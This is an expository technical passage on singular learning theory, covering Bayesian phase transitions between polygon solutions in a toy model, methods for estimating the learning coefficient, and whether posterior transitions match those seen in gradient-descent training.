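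The last column of the table comes from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each parameter. Its negative logarithm is half the sum of the squared parameters, plus a constant shared by every solution. The hexagon has longer directions and larger biases, so it is less probable under the prior, and $\Delta c=2.7535$. Including this term moves the crossing to 601. There, the hexagon's advantage in loss is $601\times0.02055=12.35$, which equals the sum of the opposing terms, 9.60 for complexity and 2.75 for the prior.

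The posterior shifts gradually around 601 examples. If these were the only two phases, the pentagon would have a probability of 90% at 477 examples, 50% at 601 and 10% at 721.

The 5⁺-gon provides an example of a tie that isn't a phase boundary. The three local free energies are:

| $n$ | Pentagon | 5⁺-gon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.1 | 79.3 | 76.6 |
| 600 | 89.6 | 95.1 | 89.7 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 124.1 | 113.3 |
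| 2,000 | 194.3 | 191.8 | 167.4 |

The 5⁺-gon's loss is only 0.00694 lower than the pentagon's and its $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher, so it overtakes the pentagon only near $n=1{,}600$. By then the hexagon has been the most probable phase for a thousand examples, and the pentagon and the 5⁺-gon each have less than a hundred-millionth of its probability. Chen and colleagues call any case of one phase overtaking another a local transition. They use "global transition" only for a change in which phase is most probable, and here only the switch from pentagon to hexagon is global.

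The 5⁺-gon and the hexagon have equal $\lambda$, so the prior alone determines where they cross. The formula gives $2.750/0.01361\approx202$ examples, but this estimate is unreliable because Chen and colleagues doubt the formula below about 400. The crossing is also another local transition, since the pentagon still has lower free energy than both.

### How much the constants matter

Near $n=601$, changing $\Delta c$ by 1 moves the crossing by about 55 examples. The constants therefore matter in practice, although they become negligible relative to $\log n$ as $n$ grows. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes generally that $nL+\lambda\log n$ approximates the free energy only up to a constant-size difference.

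The choice of prior is one source of such differences. Halving the prior's standard deviation multiplies the prior term by four and raises the crossing from 601 to about 1,043. Doubling the standard deviation instead lowers the crossing to about 485.

Chen and colleagues include only the prior's density at each solution and acknowledge that the other constants are poorly understood. One of these constants comes from the formula for an ordinary minimum, in which each pinned direction contributes a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}$ to the integral. The hexagon's free energy should therefore contain an additional $-1.5\log2\pi=-2.76$ relative to the pentagon's. This alone would cancel the prior term almost exactly and bring the prediction back to about 445. The calculation also omits the contributions of the curvatures and the size of the pentagon's flat region. The prediction of 601 is therefore not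 precise to three digits, and including the prior improves the prediction only if the omitted terms are small or cancel each other.

The crossing varies with the dataset because the posterior depends on the loss $L_n$ on the actual examples, whereas the calculation uses the expected loss $L$. On average, the pentagon's loss is 0.285 higher than the hexagon's on inputs where the ignored feature is active and 0.032 lower on all other inputs. Among 600 examples, the ignored feature is active in about 100, give or take 9. A difference of 9 changes the total loss gap by about 2.9, enough to move the crossing by roughly 160 examples.

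This variation also tends to favour the pentagon, because most of the posterior weight can fall on pentagons that leave out whichever feature happens to matter least in the data set. Comparing expected losses does not account for this advantage.

### The factor of one half

Chen and colleagues also define the loss inconsistently. Their printed likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-f(x,w)\|^2)$, where $f(x,w)$ is the network's output, so the loss in the exponent should be half the squared error. Their printed loss and numerical values both omit the half. For example, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.333, the full mean square of a value uniform between 0 and 1.

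Taking the printed likelihood literally halves $\Delta L$ to $-0.01028$ and moves the predicted crossing from 601 examples to about 1,317. The crossing more than doubles because the complexity term also grows with $n$. The paper's posterior samples switch between 600 and 700 examples, which suggests that the sampler used the full squared error, though only the code could confirm this.

The factor reflects the assumed noise variance. If the likelihood assumes normally distributed noise with variance $s^2$, the loss is the squared error divided by $2s^2$, so the printed likelihood corresponds to a variance of 1 and the printed loss to a variance of $\tfrac12$. With noisier data, each example provides less evidence against the pentagon, so justifying the hexagon takes more examples. Multiplying the loss in the exponent by a constant, which statisticians call tempering the posterior, has the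 same effect as changing the noise variance. A critical sample size is therefore meaningful only for a stated noise level or temperature.

### A boundary that moves with the amount of data

When losses alone decide, a phase boundary is a fixed curve on which $\Delta L=0$. With the complexity term, it becomes the curve on which

$$\Delta L=-\frac{\Delta\lambda\log n+\Delta c}{n}$$

The right side shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the boundary approaches the one set by the losses alone. When data are limited, the simpler solution is preferred in part of the region where the more complex one has the lower loss.

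A variation on the same model shows the size of the effect. Let the sixth feature be the active one with probability $q$ instead of $1/6$, and let the other five share the remaining probability equally. The regular hexagon has the same average loss on every feature, so its loss stays at 0.0482. A pentagon that ignores the sixth feature has an average loss of 0.0158 on the other five and $1/3$ on the ignored one:

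$$L_{\text{pentagon}}=0.0158+0.3175\,q$$

In the 5⁺-gon, the best bias on the ignored feature is $q/2$, which lowers this loss by $q^2/4$. With the same values of $\lambda$ and the prior terms as before, the hexagon has the lowest free energy when $q$ is above these values:

| Number of examples | Boundary $q$ | Solution below the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 601 | 0.167 | Pentagon |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | Pentagon |
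| 2,000 | 0.124 | Pentagon |
| 10,000 | 0.113 | 5⁺-gon |
| Unlimited | 0.112 | 5⁺-gon |

With unlimited data, the sixth feature is worth representing if it is active at least 11% of the time, but with 1,000 examples the threshold is 14%. The hexagon's competitor also changes. When data are scarce it is the plain pentagon, but at 10,000 examples it is the 5⁺-gon, because the positive bias lowers the loss enough to justify its extra complexity. A diagram drawn from losses alone would not contain the plain pentagon, because the 5⁺-gon always has a lower loss.

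This calculation keeps the hexagon regular. An optimal hexagon would adjust its angles and lengths when one feature is rarer, which would lower its loss and move every boundary to a somewhat smaller $q$. In other models, $\lambda$ may also vary along the axes of the diagram, since it depends on the data distribution as well as on the network and the prior, as *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes. Both $\Delta L$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are then functions of the control parameter.

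### Complexity at a price

Dividing the local free energy by $n$ gives

$$\frac{F_\alpha}{n}=L_\alpha+\frac{\log n}{n}\,\lambda_\alpha+\frac{c_\alpha}{n}$$

Apart from the constant, each solution's score is its loss plus its complexity $\lambda$ multiplied by a weight, $\log n/n$. The weight falls from 0.0124 at 500 examples to 0.0069 at 1,000 and 0.0009 at 10,000. A solution with a higher $\lambda$ and a lower loss becomes preferable when the weight drops below the reduction in loss divided by the increase in $\lambda$.

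This explains a pattern that Chen and colleagues derive for a sequence of transitions. If the posterior switches from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ and later from $\beta$ to $\gamma$, then, ignoring constants, the second switch must bring a smaller reduction in loss per unit of $\lambda$, because the reduction needed to offset each added unit falls as the number of examples grows. For example, consider the sequence from the 4⁺-gon, a square with one positive bias and a loss of 0.10417, to the pentagon and then the hexagon. The step to the pentagon, predicted at about 380 examples, reduces the loss by 0.035 and raises $\lambda$ by an estimated 2, a reduction of 0.018 per unit. The step to the hexagon, predicted at 601 examples, reduces the loss by 0.014 per unit.

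If a later step reduced loss more per unit of complexity than the step before it, the posterior would skip the solution between them. On a plot of loss against $\lambda$, a candidate above the straight line joining two others never has the lowest score, whatever the weight on complexity. It may still take part in local transitions, but it can't have a region in the phase diagram unless the constants favour it.

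Kolpakov (2026), in *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions*, develops the idea for any measure of complexity and any adjustable price. A solution's score is its loss plus the price times its complexity, so two solutions tie when

$$\text{price}=-\frac{\Delta\,\text{Loss}}{\Delta\,\text{Complexity}}$$

As in the Bayesian case, two solutions tie at a positive weight on complexity only if the more complex one has the lower loss. Plotted against this weight, each solution's score is a straight line whose slope is its complexity. The best score follows the lowest line, with a kink wherever the lowest line changes from one solution to another. If one draws solutions at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially with their scores, the variance of their complexity peaks at the tie between two competing solutions. One can therefore search for a transition by finding where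 this variance peaks, without knowing its location in advance.

The penalty for complexity depends on the purpose of the comparison. In Watanabe's theory, the expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$ when the model can represent the true distribution, so for prediction the penalty per unit of $\lambda$ is $1/n$ instead of $\log n/n$. If the same rule held for the polygons, the hexagon would predict new inputs better than the pentagon from about 73 examples onwards. The formula is unreliable for so few examples, but at 500 the hexagon still has a clear advantage, since its loss is 0.0206 lower per example and its extra complexity adds only 0.003. The posterior can therefore give more weight to a solution that predicts less well than its rival.

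The choice of complexity measure can also change which solution has the better score. The pentagon and the 5⁺-gon differ by 1.5 in $\lambda$ but have almost the same sum of squared parameters. If complexity is measured by half that sum, as in training with a penalty on large weights, the 5⁺-gon has the better score whenever the coefficient on complexity is below 2. If complexity is measured by $\lambda$, the coefficient has to be below 0.0046 for the 5⁺-gon to have the better score.

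Kolpakov demonstrates this with regression trees, models that make predictions by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. The trees were trained to fit a sine wave from noisy data, and Kolpakov measured their complexity in three ways. When complexity had zero weight, all three measures led to the same tree, because only the loss counted. At positive weights they led to different trees. Among the trees selected at the various weights, the one with the lowest error on clean test data had a depth of 8 when complexity meant depth, 6 when it meant the compressed size of the tree in bytes, and 11 when it meant how evenly the tree divided the training examples. A practitioner can choose among such measures to suit the purpose, but the Bayesian derivation doesn't allow this choice, because the network, the prior and the data determine $\lambda$.

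## Measuring the complexity of a solution

Comparing free energies requires a value of $\lambda$ for each candidate solution. For some simple losses, mathematicians can calculate it exactly. For many others, counting directions in weight space is enough. For the rest, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by random sampling, which is much less reliable.

### Exact values from volume

For a single weight $w$, finding $\lambda$ from the volume law $v(\varepsilon)\approx C\varepsilon^\lambda$ takes one line:

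$$w^2\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; v(\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon^{1/2},\ \lambda=\tfrac12 \qquad\qquad w^4\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; v(\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon^{1/4},\ \lambda=\tfrac14$$

If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the interval of good weights shrinks by a factor of 100 for $w^2$ but only by a factor of 10 for $w^4$. Lau, Furman and colleagues explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

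To find $\lambda$ for a model with several weights, one looks for new coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of even powers. Each coordinate gives an exponent, after a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume, and $\lambda$ is the smallest exponent. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ already has this form, with exponents $1/2$ and $1/4$, so its $\lambda$ is $1/4$. Suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss, but they are so hard to find that exact values of $\lambda$ are known for only a few kinds of model. The most realistic of these are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices without any nonlinearity. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their $\lambda$ in 2024.

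### Counting directions

Suppose the equally good weights form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. The nearly optimal weights then fill a tube around the surface, with a radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Each direction that raises the loss contributes a factor of $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ to the volume, so $\lambda$ is half the number of such directions.

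The hexagon in the toy model with six features has 18 parameters: 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all six feature vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, and moving in any of the other 17 independent directions in parameter space raises it, so $\lambda=17/2=8.5$.

The pentagon has three more free directions, which are the bias and two weights of the feature it ignores. The weights can move a little without changing any output because the negative biases keep the affected outputs at zero. Of the 18 directions, 14 raise the loss, so $\lambda=7$. In the 5⁺-gon, the ignored feature's bias is positive, so its output responds to small changes. The bias and both weights are then no longer free, and 17 directions again raise the loss.

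For these three solutions, Chen and colleagues checked the second derivatives to confirm that the loss rises quadratically. Without quadratic growth, counting the directions that raise the loss can give the wrong $\lambda$. For example, the loss $w^4$ has one direction that raises it, which would suggest $\lambda=1/2$, but its second derivative at zero is zero, which would suggest $\lambda=0$. The true value lies between the two. For smooth losses, $\lambda$ always lies between these two counts or equals one of them, so when they agree, they give $\lambda$ exactly.

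The 4-gons do not pass this check. Their corners are at right angles and have zero bias, so rotating one corner slightly in one direction creates interference that passes the ReLU, while rotating it in the other direction does not. The second derivatives at the solution therefore depend on the side from which they are taken. With four features, Chen and colleagues get $\lambda$ = 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 for the ordinary 4-gon, depending on the side. For most 4-gons with six features, they have no theoretical value and estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. The simplest exception is the 4-gon with all corners switched off, where $\lambda=0$ because every nearby network also outputs zero.

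Counting also works for some much larger models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) studies a linear network with $200r$ weights that maps 100 inputs to $r$ hidden units and back to 100 outputs. Multiplying the hidden units by any invertible $r\times r$ matrix and undoing it in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. This gives $r^2$ free directions, so $\lambda=(200r-r^2)/2$, which is 950 for ten hidden units.

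### The sampling estimator

When counting is not possible, researchers mostly use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. It measures how much the loss rises when random noise pushes the weights around near the solution:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$ and set $t=n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss, with a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise:

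$$w \leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[t\,\nabla L_n(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big]+\text{noise with variance }\eta$$

3. Repeat this many times, usually computing the gradient on a small batch of examples. The resulting sequence of weights is called a chain.
4. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $t$:

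$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The user chooses the step size $\eta$ and the pull strength $\gamma$. With small enough steps, the chain samples from a posterior in which $t$ replaces $n$, and the pull keeps the samples near $w^*$.

This works because the average excess loss is $\lambda/t$, by the same integral over excess loss that gave the free energy, so multiplying by $t$ recovers $\lambda$. In principle any large $t$ would work. The choice $t = n/\log n$ comes from Watanabe's proof that the average of $nL_n$ then matches the free energy to leading order.

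The pull towards $w^*$ introduces a bias. In a direction where the loss is $\tfrac12hw^2$, perfect sampling gives a contribution of

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{th}{th+\gamma}$$

instead of $1/2$. The bias is negligible in steep directions, but a direction with curvature well below $\gamma/t$ hardly counts at all.

### Failures in the toy model

Chen and colleagues used the estimator to follow networks during training, with $n=1{,}000$, $\gamma=1$, a step size of 0.001 and 500 steps. At some of the most degenerate 4-gons the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. These solutions have a high loss, and the chain had moved into a neighbouring phase with a lower one, so the average loss was below the starting loss. The solutions were still ordered correctly, with lower estimates for more degenerate ones.

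At $n=1{,}000$, even a low-loss solution is hard to isolate. For the hexagon, $t$ is about 145, so the average loss should rise by $8.5/145=0.059$, nearly three times the difference in loss between the hexagon and the pentagon. Loss alone will therefore not keep the chain inside one phase. At $n=5{,}000$ the expected rise is only 0.014.

For a more careful set of estimates, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 examples, a weaker pull ($\gamma=0.1$) and 10,000 steps. They chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions, as low as $5\times10^{-7}$ for the most degenerate. They ran ten chains per solution and discarded any chain that had more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss.

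| Solution | $\lambda$ from counting | Estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high. The one for the 5⁺-gon exceeds 9, the largest possible value for a network with 18 parameters. Discarding the chains that found a lower loss may have contributed to the overestimates, since it removes low values from the average.

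The usual remedies are a smaller step size and a stronger pull. Both keep the chain near the solution, but they have drawbacks. With a smaller step size, the chain needs more steps, and the estimate will be too low if it hasn't had time to spread out. If the pull is strong enough to overwhelm the gradient, the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along the chain to see whether it has levelled off. They also recommend checking numerical error with a standard test, the acceptance probability, and tuning the step size until the average probability is between 0.9 and 0.95.

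### Calibration and large models

Deep linear networks are the best test because their true $\lambda$ is known. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of them, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the theoretical values across this range. This required separate tuning for each network size, and some chains still diverged.

No existing theorem explains this success. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that convergence proofs for such samplers usually require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a two-layer linear network is already a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient grows as the cube of distance. The basic version of the sampler provably diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore test samplers empirically, using a benchmark that can generate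 solutions of differing degeneracy within the same network, as is the case when comparing phases. The most accurate of the five common samplers they tested adapts the step size for each weight to the typical size of that weight's gradient.

Lakkapragada's results are less reassuring. For the linear network with $r$ hidden units, the fitted curve was $-0.43r^2+87r$ plus a constant, where theory gives $-0.5r^2+100r$. The fit has the right shape, but both coefficients are about 13% too small.

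For polynomials fitted to 500 data points, the estimates were also below the theoretical value, which is half the number of coefficients. A likely explanation is that the loss is almost flat in some directions. For inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, $x^{10}$ is at most 0.001, so changing its coefficient barely affects the loss. With $\gamma=1$ and $t=80$, that coefficient alone contributes less than 0.0001 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Lakkapragada's polynomials also went up to degree 1,000, and 500 data points can't determine more than 500 coefficients. The estimate therefore reflects how many directions the data can resolve at this sample size. That may be closer to how the posterior behaves with 500 examples, but it isn't the $\lambda$ in the formula. Lakkapragada instead suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials identical there, which would lower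 the true $\lambda$, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

Large language models have no known true value of $\lambda$ to compare estimates with. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated $\lambda$ for the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The theoretical setting of $t$ was not stable enough, so they used $t=30$ with a strong pull of $\gamma=300$ and only 100 to 200 steps per chain. By the formula above, a direction with a curvature of 10 then contributes 0.25, and one with a curvature of 1 contributes 0.05. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on $t$, although in theory they shouldn't, and that the bias may be systematic. If the settings stay fixed, such estimates can show whether $\lambda$ rises or falls during training, but they are not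 accurate enough to use in the equation for $n_{cr}$.

### Description length

Another measure of complexity is the length of the message needed to describe the solution. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the weights, rounded to some precision, and then the data, encoded using the network those weights define. Finer rounding makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. This approach selects the solution with the shortest total message.

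Urdshals and colleagues prove that a suitable two-part code exceeds the ideal length by $\lambda\log n$, up to smaller terms. The code gives a solution with relative volume $v$ a name of length $\log(1/v)$, so solutions that occupy more volume get shorter names. With $n$ examples, the best tolerance $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/n$, and since $v$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the name has length $\lambda\log n$. This description length agrees with the free energy to leading order. The proof assumes that the network can represent the data distribution exactly, which the pentagon and the hexagon can't.

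Urdshals and colleagues also tested the connection in Pythia models by rounding the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed more levels, and the relationship was nearly linear over selected ranges of checkpoints ($R^2\ge0.98$).

This support is weaker than it looks, because both quantities mostly rise during training and would be correlated even if they had little to do with each other. The theory also predicts that the number of *bits* per weight grows linearly with $\lambda$, so the number of levels should grow exponentially, which looks straight only over a short range. The prediction is informal too, because it compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of good weights without checking that the cell fits inside the region of good weights. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2$ and does not depend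 on $w_2$, an evenly spaced grid has to be fine enough for $w_1$ and wastes the same precision on $w_2$. The pattern was also rougher with other ways of compressing the network.

### Program complexity

People also often call a solution simple when a short program could compute it. *The generalization phase diagram* defines the complexity of a task as the size of the smallest circuit that solves it with at most a given error. Its example is a program that has to recognise ten-letter strings that begin with any prefix on a list. With an alphabet of 100 letters, always answering "no" is wrong 10% of the time. Learning the only one-letter prefix on the list reduces the error to 9%. Removing the next percentage point requires learning 100 two-letter prefixes, and the one after that requires 10,000 three-letter prefixes. The minimum circuit size therefore rises in steps as the permitted error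 falls.

This measure doesn't depend on any particular network, but finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. Using it to predict a phase boundary also assumes that training favours short programs, which a Bayesian posterior over weights need not do. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that outputs

$$w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=1$ the loss rises quadratically, so $f_1$ has $\lambda=1/2$. If $f_2$ is the target, the loss near $w=0$ rises as $w^{16}$, so $\lambda=1/16$. If the two functions differ by a mean square of 1, then at a tolerance of 0.0001 about 56% of the weights are good enough for the lookup table, but only 0.13% are good enough for the simple function. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that in real networks the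 two kinds of complexity are more closely related, but nobody has proved that.

### Weight norm

The sum of the squared weights is the easiest measure to compute. It is the right measure if training minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights and reaches the minimum. In the Bayesian calculation, this sum enters only through the constant $c$.

Unlike $\lambda$, the norm depends on how the network expresses a function. In an ordinary ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases entering a layer by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 doesn't change any output. For a path with two weights of 1, this raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01. The true $\lambda$ stays the same, because smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect it. Lau and colleagues confirmed that the estimate also stays the same as the scaling factor varies over eight orders of magnitude, but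 they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the scaling.

The two measures can change together. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a stronger penalty on large weights, the estimated $\lambda$ fell. It also fell with higher learning rates and smaller batches, which involve no explicit penalty. The measures are still distinct, since the hexagon and the 5⁺-gon have the same $\lambda$ but the hexagon's sum of squares is 76% larger.

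### How an error in λ moves the boundary

The switch from pentagon to hexagon shows how accurate $\lambda$ has to be. Keep the difference in loss at $-0.02055$ and the prior term at 2.7535, and vary only the difference in $\lambda$:

| $\Delta\lambda$ | Where the value comes from | $n_{cr}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the number of parameters, or weight norm alone | 134 |
| 1.0 | Counting one direction too few | 429 |
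| 1.32 | Sampling estimates | 539 |
| 1.5 | Correct count | 601 |
| 2.0 | Counting one direction too many | 782 |

Near 601, an error of 0.1 in $\Delta\lambda$ moves the boundary by about 35 examples. The sampling estimates come fairly close because both are too high by a similar amount, so most of the error cancels. This is partly luck, because even if all ten chains for each solution had survived, the random error in the difference would be about 0.33, or roughly 115 examples. The same estimates also put the 5⁺-gon's $\lambda$ 0.9 above the hexagon's, although the two are equal.

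The problem gets worse in larger networks. For a network with 1.9 million parameters that recognises handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated a $\lambda$ of about 1,000. If the $\lambda$ of two solutions differed by 10, a 5% error in one estimate would be about 50, five times the difference. Where possible, it is therefore safer to count only the directions in which two solutions differ, as with the pentagon's three extra free directions, than to subtract one large estimate from another.

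## Testing the boundary against the posterior and against training

According to the free energy calculation, the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. Samples from the posterior can test this prediction, but they don't show whether a network trained by gradient descent makes the same switch. Chen and colleagues tested both on the same model and found the switch in the posterior samples but never in training.

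### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues used the same six-feature model and prior as in the free energy calculation. They sampled with the No-U-Turn sampler, which follows the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves through parameter space and adjusts their length automatically. For each data set they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each, ran 5,000 more and kept every tenth. This gave 3,000 samples per data set, with ten data sets for each value of $n$.

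They sorted the samples by shape. If the six feature directions are drawn as arrows from one point, the number of corners is the number of tips that would touch a rubber band stretched around them all. The number of positive biases then separates the pentagon from the 5⁺-gon. This rule makes some mistakes, but it still works when the pentagon's ignored feature has a short arrow of its own, as it can. An arrow longer than about 0.3 triggers other outputs and raises the loss, while the pentagon's sides are 0.95 from the centre. The sixth tip therefore stays well inside the band, so it isn't counted as a corner.

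Between 600 and 700 examples, the most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon. The hexagon has the lower loss at every $n$, so the pentagon would never be favored on loss alone. With the prior included and equal $\lambda$, the switch would come at 134 examples. If the other terms in the calculation are right, a switch between 600 and 700 means that the hexagon's $\lambda$ is 1.5 to 1.8 higher than the pentagon's. Counting directions gives a difference of 1.5, and one more direction would make it 2.0.

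The agreement is less precise than it looks. Random differences between data sets move the crossing by about 160 examples, so an average over ten data sets is still uncertain by about 50. The constants left out of the calculation could move the crossing further.

The samples were also more mixed than the formula predicts. At 1,000 examples, the formula gives the pentagon a probability of about 0.06%, or about two samples in a run of 3,000. In the run Chen and colleagues show, the pentagons form a distinct minor cluster, and a few 5⁺-gons also appear. Some excess of pentagons is expected, because variation between data sets tends to favour them.

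### Four and five features

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fewer features. With four, the square reproduces every input exactly and a triangle can't, so the theory predicts that the square dominates at every sample size, which is what they found.

With five features, the theory predicts a switch from square to pentagon, and the samples showed this switch. The 4⁺-gon never became the most common shape, although its loss of 0.057 is lower than the plain square's 0.067. Its $\lambda$ is higher by 1, so under the formula it becomes more probable than the square only at about 650 examples, and by then the pentagon, with a loss of 0.016, is far more probable than both.

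These checks support the predicted order of the phases more strongly than they support the position of any boundary. The square has no single value of $\lambda$, so the predicted switch to the pentagon could lie anywhere from about 190 to 380 examples.

### Where the samples are unreliable

Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the six-feature results with fewer than 400 examples. The posterior is then so spread out that many samples lie near the border between two regions, or barely resemble the solution their region is named after.

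With a lot of data, the sampler fails because the posterior shrinks tightly around each solution and a chain can no longer cross from one to another. At 4,000 examples, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it. Only one of them found the hexagon, and the share of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains had started at the hexagon. That share did not reflect the posterior, since by the formula the hexagon is more than $10^{22}$ times as probable as the 5⁺-gon at this sample size.

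At 1,000 examples, by contrast, every chain visited the less probable phases as well as the hexagon. The test of the pentagon-to-hexagon boundary works because the switch happens to fall between these two limits. A switch at 50 or 10,000 examples would have been much harder to check this way.

### What happened in training

In the training experiments, Chen and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, here 20 examples from a fixed training set of 1,000. Each run started at a 4-gon, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the parameters, and lasted 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. They chose this start so that runs would pass through high-loss solutions early, where transitions are easy to see, but a transition occurred for only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds.

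In the other experiment, they started 400 runs at random samples from the posterior for 100 examples and trained them for 5,000 passes on 1,000 examples. The runs spent most of their time on plateaus, where the losses matched those of the catalogued polygons.

A dynamical transition is a move from one such plateau to another during a single run. The table lists all the sequences that Chen and colleagues report. Each plus stands for an ignored feature with a positive bias, and each minus stands for a corner that a large negative bias has switched off.

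| Sequence | Loss | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 | 1.9 → 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 | 2.6 → 3.4 → 5.3 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 | 4.1 → 5.8 → 7.7 → 9.9 |

The values of $\lambda$ come from estimates made for each solution separately from the runs. Cruder estimates made during the runs also jumped at each transition. Across all eight steps, the loss falls and the estimated $\lambda$ rises, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

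In every step in the table except the last, the network gains a working corner and loses a positive bias, which means it starts to represent a feature for which it previously output only a constant.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The same polygons appear as phases of the posterior and as plateaus in training. Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that the transitions are related too. For every dynamical transition from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, there is also a Bayesian transition from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, a sample size at which $\beta$ overtakes $\alpha$ in the posterior. Neither phase has to be the most probable one.

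The evidence is the pattern in the table. If we ignore the constants in the free energy, a solution with a lower loss and a higher $\lambda$ than its rival always has the lower free energy once the sample is large enough. Chen and colleagues also plotted the free energies with the prior term included and allowed for the uncertainty in $\lambda$. They conclude that six of the eight steps probably have a Bayesian counterpart.

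The analysis was inconclusive for the steps from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻⁻ and from 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻. With the estimates in the table and the prior term, the free energies cross at only about 23 and 14 examples. The estimates of $\lambda$ differ by 0.2 and 0.07, while their standard deviations are between 0.8 and 1.0. The true differences could easily be negative, in which case the crossings might not exist.

The support for the other six is indirect. Five have predicted crossings between about 80 and 380 examples, where Chen and colleagues doubt the formula. The sixth is the pentagon's late crossing with the 5⁺-gon, near 1,600 examples. Posterior samples have not directly confirmed any of the eight crossings.

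The step from pentagon to 5⁺-gon took place in training on 1,000 examples, where the formula still gives the pentagon the lower free energy, by 3.4. The network therefore moved to a solution that was less probable given its training data, although the margin is small enough that the omitted constants could reverse it. This does not contradict the hypothesis, which requires only that the two solutions' free energies cross at some sample size, not necessarily that of the training set.

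That also makes it a fairly weak hypothesis. Gradient training tends to lower the loss anyway, so only the rise in $\lambda$ is informative, and that rise has a rival explanation. In linear networks, gradient descent moves from one saddle to the next, learning the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. This produces the same sequence from simple to complex solutions without reference to a posterior. Chen and colleagues cite work on these dynamics as a precedent for their own results.

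A better test would be a transition in which $\lambda$ falls while the loss hardly changes, because the formula then gives no crossing unless the constants create one. Delayed generalisation may provide such cases.

### The switch that training never made

The converse of the hypothesis fails for the best-supported Bayesian transition with six features, the switch from pentagon to hexagon. The switch is clear in the posterior samples, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in a training run. They suggest that it may be possible in training but very improbable at each step.

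The pentagon's three extra free directions suggest a stronger obstacle. As long as the ignored feature's bias is clearly below zero, small changes to that bias and the feature's two weights leave every output unchanged. The gradient in these directions is exactly zero for every training example, and so is the noise from small batches, so SGD has no way to start growing a sixth corner.

If the bias is close enough to zero for some input to switch the output on, the network can move to the 5⁺-gon. But it would get stuck there too, because the loss rises in every direction except rotation. It would have to climb out of this local minimum to reach the hexagon.

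Outputs that have dropped to zero also help explain where the other sequences stop. Three of the four end at a square with no positive bias left, at losses between 0.111 and 0.222. A feature with zero weights and a negative bias again receives no gradient. At 1,000 examples, the formula gives even the best of these squares less than a trillionth of the hexagon's probability.

### Why the posterior and training can differ

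A Bayesian transition happens as the number of examples $n$ grows, whereas a dynamical transition happens as the weights change, usually with $n$ fixed. The posterior at each $n$ does not depend on the posterior at any other $n$. Chen and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 examples throughout, so the posterior did not change during a run.

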